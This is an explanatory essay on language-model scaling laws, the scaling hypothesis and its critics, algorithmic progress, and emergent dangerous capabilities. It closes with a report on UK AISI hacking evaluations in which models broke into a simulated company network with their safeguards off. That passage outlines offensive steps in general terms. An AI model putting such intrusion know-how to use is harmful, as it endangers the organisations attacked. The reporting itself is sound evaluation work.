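Kaplan estimated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this approach. For example, GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

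Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as many of each.

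"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan's group to how they scheduled training. Developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters during a run, and the final loss is lowest if they time this slowdown to the length of the run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured early in training were higher than those of a run planned to stop at that point. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

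Hoffmann's group summed up their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training. The group tested the formula by building Chinchilla, a model that used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters.

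| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

A shortage of training text hurt Gopher's predictions almost five times as much as its limited size did, so it made sense to give up parameters for more text. Chinchilla, which made this trade, did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Its training also used a different procedure for adjusting the parameters, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. Chinchilla also needs only a quarter as much compute per token to run.

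The formula's constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs by reading the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts, and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

Hoffmann's group rounded one exponent too far, and their fitting program stopped before it found the best values. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with the group's other two methods. Epoch AI notes that other researchers had already used the faulty constants to weigh the carbon footprint of training against loss, and to argue that developers might run out of text.

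With the new constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, a gap less than half as large as the original formula predicted. The new constants also raise the estimated minimum loss, which puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above it instead of 0.25. Further scaling could therefore reduce loss by less than developers had thought.

These formulas describe a pattern in experiments, and nobody has derived them from a settled theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is unclear. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula predicts loss less accurately the further researchers extrapolate beyond the compute of the training runs they fitted it to.

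Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the goal is the lowest loss from a given training budget. Qwen3-1.7B trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter. That is a poor use of training compute, but it can make sense for a model that will serve many requests, because a smaller model needs less compute for each one.

### From prediction to general ability

None of this mathematics mentions intelligence. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen supplied the connection with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

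1. People draw on logic, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people when they write. A model that predicted varied text as well as a person could would need equivalent abilities.
2. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and GPT-3 gave no sign that the fall was about to stop.
3. GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not, although its design was almost the same.
4. Further scale should therefore bring further abilities, and eventually general intelligence.

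Branwen explains the first step by following a model through its training. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. (Bits measure the same quantity as nats, but with base-2 logarithms.) Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

Once a model has learned the easier patterns, the remaining gains are tiny. Learning to match "she" to a woman's name reduces loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who in a story is dead reduces it by far less. Much of what people would call thinking therefore reduces loss only slightly, so training does little to teach it until the model has learned the easier patterns.

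Size and variety matter because they make shortcuts fail. A model can at first lower its loss by memorising particular sums, but the web contains too many to memorise, so a general method of adding eventually predicts the text better and takes up less of the network. Branwen expects the same to happen with reasoning and with learning new tasks from examples.

Branwen had long doubted this argument. Perfect prediction might require intelligence in principle, but it might also require more text than exists, or a model too large to build. GPT-3 removed most of those doubts. The essay wrongly gives GPT-3's loss as half of GPT-2's, apparently because it compares a figure in bits for GPT-2 with one in nats for GPT-3. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. If anything, correcting the mistake strengthens Branwen's case, since a smaller fall in loss had brought the same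 new abilities.

This explanation is weakest in linking lower loss to particular abilities. A scaling law can predict a model's loss before anyone trains it, but not whether the model will be able to prove a theorem. Branwen asked what a further 30% fall in loss would bring and answered, "I don't know." Chinchilla shows how loosely loss and ability are connected. Its predicted loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, yet its average exam score was more than seven points higher. It still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

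### The case for disappointment

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) challenged this step of the argument in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost agreed that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but questioned how quickly those abilities would arrive. If ten times more compute makes a model noticeably more intelligent, the scaling laws matter a great deal. If the important abilities appear only when loss is almost at its minimum, they might require a hundred more tenfold increases in compute, and no one will ever reach them.

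Branwen's evidence for fast progress was that GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought people had measured the improvement badly. OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting a few solved examples in its prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. BERT-Large usually saw more examples, but the comparison still suggests that much of the ability was already present in small models.

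A prompt also tests whether the model can do a task and whether it can identify which task the user wants. Another pseudonymous researcher, janus, examined GPT-3's translations from French and found that without examples in the prompt, it often didn't attempt a translation and might produce more French instead. The examples seem to have indicated the task to a model that could already translate French.

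nost had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. The larger ones went on longer before they failed, but the failures were just as absurd. In one sample, GPT-3 wrote a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital. nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine writing but remain weak at abstract reasoning.

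The best reply came from janus, in a comment on nost's post. Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing k steps is

P = p^k

On a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A barely noticeable improvement on each step can therefore make a model succeed at a task it used to fail almost every time. nost found this point new and useful, but replied that it applies only while a model's reliability is in the range where small gains greatly change the success rate. Ordinary writing improves gradually, because an odd word choice seldom ruins a whole text.

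By the time the post appeared, nost had already withdrawn some of its claims. The draft had called sudden jumps in ability very rare, but early results from a large set of new tests showed that some abilities jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

### How the forecasts have fared

nost wanted to know how much ability each increase in scale brings, and researchers can now give a rough answer. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests into one scale, on which the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126. Meta released its first LLaMA models together in February 2023, in four sizes. On Epoch AI's figures, the models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters score 96, 100, 107 and 110. The margins of error are wide, and the two larger models also trained on more text. Still, each step up in size brought a higher score, and it took a ninefold increase in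 parameters to gain 14 points, nowhere near a hundred tenfold increases.

The forecast of weak reasoning was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. nost was closer to the truth about unevenness. Mowshowitz quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with odd gaps in its abilities.

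*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, reviews Branwen's original essay and makes new forecasts, with notes added in 2025 on how some of them turned out. Branwen expected large gains from having models write out their reasoning, and suggested that mathematics might be the field where AI next surprised everyone. Both were good forecasts. Branwen also inferred from Hoffmann's results that developers would stop adding parameters to dense models, which use every parameter on every token, and that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model.

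Branwen's worst forecast was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT six months later. Other forecasts remain open, including one that the largest image-recognition models would become immune to pictures designed to fool them, a question researchers have largely stopped working on. Branwen's forecasts were more accurate about what models would be able to do than about what people would do with them, although this assessment is partly Branwen's own.

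### Reinforcement learning and time to answer

The models that disproved nost's forecast differed from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers now call training on text prediction **pretraining**, because more training follows it. Since 2024, they have also increased two other uses of compute.

The first is **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to correct answers. The model no longer has to imitate human writing, so it can learn methods that are rare or missing in its training text.

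The other is the compute used while answering. A **reasoning model** writes out its working before it gives an answer, which lets it try several approaches and check the results. A model that writes a hundred times as much uses about a hundred times the compute, with no change in its size. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens useful enough to justify the compute. In 2021, janus pointed out that GPT-3 could not go back and correct a mistake it had written down. Reasoning models often do, so a wrong step need not make the final answer wrong, and the p^k formula applies less strongly to them.

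The amounts of computation can be very large. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, $26.54 would buy up to 660,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels.

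It is harder to say how much ability these methods have added. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the estimated change, and the scores from before 2023 are uncertain.

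Comparing two versions of one model is more convincing. In July 2025 Alibaba released its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in a version that reasons at length and a version that answers directly. The reasoning version scores 144.8 on Epoch AI's index, and the direct version scores 139.0. The best models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the reasoning version was ahead by roughly a year's progress at the same size.

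This evidence supports the scaling hypothesis in its broad form, because reinforcement learning is also a simple, general method that developers apply to varied tasks at large scale. Branwen's 2020 essay imagined a much larger successor to GPT-3 at the core of an agent that learned by reinforcement from thousands of tasks, including coding. In 2025 Branwen added a note that this had "roughly" come true.

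The narrower claim, that better prediction of text would be enough by itself, has held up less well. Parameters and training tokens are no longer enough to predict what a model can do. Hoffmann's formula has no term for reinforcement learning or answer length, so it can't explain the gap between the two versions of Qwen3. Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds one.

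### The record to late 2026

From the first reasoning models in September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would have reached roughly 167 by November 2026, but in its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Revisions to the index may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 in the same newsletter, up from 166 earlier.

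The distance between two scores on this index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind them, so a point is not a fixed quantity of ability, and a straight line on the chart doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, compares a point on the index to a point of IQ. Differences between subjects are also lost in a single score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives that model 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index doesn't separate scale from other causes either, including better methods, which Epoch AI estimates cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year.

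The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. We would expect a sudden rise like this from janus's arithmetic, because a freelance project takes many steps and a client won't accept work that is only partly right.

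Fable 5.2 still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

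## Whether size itself does the work

The most capable models have usually been among the largest of their time, but they have usually also had newer methods and better training text. This makes it hard to tell how much of their ability comes from size. Some critics point to small models that match or beat much larger ones. Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means, whatever its size.

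### Where larger models stop helping

Varoquaux and colleagues plotted performance against model size, measured by memory or running time, on six kinds of task: outlining structures in medical scans, finding objects in photographs, labelling every part of a scene, making predictions from tables, judging how similar two texts are, and understanding text. Performance levelled off on all six, though at very different sizes. A 0.7-gigabyte model was good at finding objects, while understanding text could take more than 20 gigabytes.

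For data in tables, tree-based models, which sort cases by a series of simple questions such as whether a customer is over forty, predicted better than neural networks of any size and ran much faster. Varoquaux's group also cite research on epilepsy surgery patients in which a simple statistical formula predicted later seizures as well as deep learning did. Anyone with one well-defined task therefore has good reason to try a small model first.

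The plots are less informative about the frontier, partly because a test score has a ceiling. Suppose that every tenfold increase in size halved a model's errors. A model that began with 80% of answers right would rise to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The curve flattens even though each step still halves the errors. Researchers call this flattening near the maximum **benchmark saturation**. Once most models score near the maximum, the test no longer shows which is better, and researchers have to write a harder one.

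Diminishing returns can set in well before a perfect score, so ceilings don't fully explain them. Varoquaux's group cite an estimate that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition, would take 567 times as much compute. They also report that language models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion, and Llama 3, also with 8 billion, beat Falcon, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which built Aya, at the time.

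That trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the best small model with every large one, including the bad ones, and so doesn't show that the best small models beat the best large ones. Scale also includes training data and compute, not just parameters. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while BLOOM's developers used about 366 billion. By the 6ND rule, the small Llama 3 took nearly twice as much training compute as BLOOM. Falcon is a better example for Hooker, since it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about five times as much compute as the small Llama 3, and still performed worse than it.

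Some small models also get their ability from large ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, but developers had to train BERT first.

Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that among smaller models, some developers got the same performance as others with as little as 1/61 of the compute. At the frontier, where training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, differences in compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. These findings fit both sides' evidence, since a developer's methods can make a large difference at a given size, but the best models have still depended mainly on more compute.

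### Dividing the credit between compute and method

To separate compute from method over a longer period, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

Here a is the yearly rate of improvement, and training tokens follow a similar formula with their own rate. The best fit implied that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

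Over about nine years, that adds up to a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. The compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for somewhat under two-thirds of the combined growth. Ho's group also used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%.

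These figures are uncertain. Methods improved as budgets grew, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated statistically, and Ho's group did not observe a 22,000-fold saving directly. The group also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing savings by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its improvements one at a time with older techniques, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than half. Together, the improvements, including the Transformer design itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM, the design that most language models used before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still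 far short of 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that some methods save more as training runs get larger. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−α with an old method and as C^−β with a new one. The new method then matches a run of the old one on C ÷ f as much compute, where

f = k × C^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, f is the same at every scale. If β is larger, f grows with compute. With α at 0.08 and β at 0.10, for example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 1.6 times larger.

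Gundlach's group found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. By their extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute, switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient, and Hoffmann's better balance of parameters and text multiplied that by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to a factor of 3,360. The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

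It is hard to say what share of progress comes from better methods when a method's benefit depends on scale. Suppose a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 on small runs and 350 on large ones. If developers adopt the design and then scale up, it appears to bring a tenfold gain, and the rest appears to come from scale. If they scale up first, the design appears to bring a 350-fold gain. Both accounts are correct, because the extra gain requires both the design and the larger scale.

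However, Gundlach's group extrapolated the trend to roughly 100,000 times the compute used in its LSTM runs, and its largest model had 29 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

Training text may matter more than either study could show. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Both gains were measured in small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. Patel and Han suspect that newer methods helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure.

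| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy question-answering tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

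Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and treats the agreement between the cost of training and the cost of running models as reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, since falling running costs mostly reflect distillation. I find the second argument persuasive enough not to trust any single rate. The evidence does rule out the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, in which only size matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that developers could have reached today's frontier without scaling up.

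### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is trained on. Their argument doesn't depend on any of these measurements. They define meaning as a link between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey by it, or communicative intent. Understanding an expression means working back from the words to the intent. The training text contains only the words, or "form", and nothing in it shows the intents, so the model has no way to learn the link.

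"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus can't work out what to advise, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

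The argument combines a definition, which no test score can refute, with a prediction that systems trained on form alone will fail at tasks that need meaning. As an example, Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2 couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could. But GPT-3 was already adding two-digit numbers almost without error the year their paper was published.

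A later experiment also counts against the reasoning. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves fitted the altered board. The network had built a model of the board, which its training data never showed. Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board, while text describes the world much less completely.

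Current models also learn from more than form. Many train on images, and reinforcement learning rewards models when their programs run or their answers are right. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its data included a connection to the world. Their argument therefore applies less and less to the systems people use, even if it was right about text alone.

### The garden path

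In 2021 Bender and colleagues used this argument to criticize the field. If a large model can pass tests of understanding just by manipulating form, they asked, have researchers learned anything about building machines that understand, or have they been "led down the garden path"?

In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which the taker chooses which of two statements supports an argument. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers, and BERT had learned to use them as clues. When Niven and Kao balanced the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

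The same explanation doesn't account for the strongest results of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean community confirmed it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude had no existing proof to copy, and the clues in wording that BERT exploited don't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

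Bender told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn things outside its training data means "expecting magic". The training text contained the definitions and earlier theorems that the proof needed, but not the proof itself. If "outside its training data" includes new combinations of known ideas, the proof refutes the remark. Otherwise, the remark is compatible with such a system solving famous problems.

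The ARC-AGI tests were designed to rule out memorised answers. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules it has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

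That score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. Nearly thirty points therefore came from the software around the model, with no change in its size. The Riemann proof doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because Alpöge guided the early work and Claude's training involved much more than text prediction.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects that claims about what models can do extrapolate from a limited set of test questions. She argues that such claims are unsupported without a theory of how a model gets its answers. This is a reasonable warning about ARC-AGI-3, because a perfect score on one set of puzzles doesn't prove a general ability to reason. It applies less to the proof, because the theorem was itself the goal and people can value it without extrapolating from it.

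The charge of wasted effort is harder to test, because nobody can say what researchers would have found if they had spent the money and time on other approaches. The suggestion that scaling led nowhere has proved wrong, but Bender's group cared about understanding language, and a system that proves theorems may teach linguists very little about that. Some mathematicians now have a similar complaint. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies treating those problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians solve them to understand something.

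### A description or a hypothesis

Two of the 2021 authors restated their position in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell published a post titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. She applies "stochastic parrot" to language models, not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. She explains that the phrase refers to how a model learns to continue text from probabilities, not to repeating sentences word for word. She also defends it as a guard against assuming that whatever produces humanlike text must think like a human.

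In her May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes what language models do and is not a hypothesis to disprove. This fits her earlier remarks to WHYY that people reuse other people's phrases with communicative intent, because the phrases mean something to them.

The original passage did make claims that could be false, though. In it, Bender and her co-authors deny that a language model means to communicate anything, has an internal model of the world, or takes account of what its reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), a writer sympathetic to the paper, went through the passage sentence by sentence and found the last claim the hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader. The claim about a model of the world can also be tested by experiment, as the Othello network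 shows.

If we accept Bender's present account, no proof or test score can refute the phrase "stochastic parrot", but we also can't use it to predict that any task will stay out of reach. People who quote it as a reason to expect larger models to stop improving are claiming more than she does. They need separate evidence of a limit, such as a shortage of training text or a failure of the scaling laws.

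The objections to energy use and undocumented training data in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" apply however capable a model is. Its ability matters only in deciding whether its benefits justify those harms. A model that can prove theorems may justify more electricity than one that can only chat, but it may also be able to do more harm, and calling it a parrot is no reason to think otherwise.

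## From general capability to danger

The training that lets a model prove theorems can also give it harmful skills, such as breaking into computer networks. AI safety researchers worry that a developer may not discover such a skill until after releasing the model. The Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why this could happen.

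### Predictable averages, unpredictable skills

Developers train language models on text about almost everything, and they don't choose which skills a model learns. It may learn any skill that helps it predict the text. Because the text covers subjects such as chemistry, fraud and computer security, some of those skills could be used to do great harm.

Scaling laws give little warning that a model will gain a particular skill, because they predict only the average loss, which any one skill barely affects. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a larger model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.00004, which is too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli's group compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

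A company can therefore be confident that its next model will be better without knowing what it will be better at. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) calls this "buying a mystery box". Branwen had already complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers had no coherent idea of "what specific achievements should cause alarm".

Developers can test the finished model, but only for skills that someone thinks to test. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, seemed to have one narrow use until players found they could get it to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. If a model has a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test for, the public may be using the model before anyone finds out.

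A larger model is not necessarily dangerous. The argument is more worrying if skills appear suddenly or if testers are poor at anticipating them.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability **emergent** if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Ganguli's group give GPT-3's arithmetic as an example. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the full 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

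Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they found that sharp jumps appear when researchers use all-or-nothing scores, such as whether the whole answer is exactly right. Meanwhile, the model's probability of giving each correct token can rise smoothly.

The p^k formula given earlier shows how this happens. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Success on the whole task is more than five times as common, though a researcher who scores single steps sees a rise of only 15 points.

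The same reasoning accounts for much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, then getting 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right corresponds to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The improvement in digit accuracy is still large, but it no longer looks like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

Hacking tests show the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Under the same token limit, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden this improvement, because all seven models would have scored zero.

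However, some jumps may be real under any score. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Below that number, no score would reveal gradual progress. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump is a mirage, but the problem is artificial and doesn't show that dangerous skills in large models depend on such a minimum.

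Forecasting has improved since 2022, though mainly under controlled conditions. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law when researchers control how they train the models. The trend often fails to hold for models in real use, which have different training methods and noisy test scores. Models with similar training compute can also differ widely in performance, because the training after pretraining brings out abilities in some that stay hidden in others.

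*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it rising smoothly. Whatever the answer, the rise from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger, because an attacker needs the whole attack to work. A finer score can give an earlier warning, but only if testers know beforehand which steps to measure.

### The hardest hacking test

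Of the dangerous skills, hacking has the most detailed public evidence. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

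AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. The models began with a connection to the network and no login details. They had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department, which would give them control of its Windows computers.

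Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several of the test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

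- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

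The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. But AISI notes that better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results. These conditions make it hard to predict how the models would do against a particular company. The improvement from one model to the next is less in doubt, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

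AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second condition.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain in one generation, but the model still failed 62% of the challenges.

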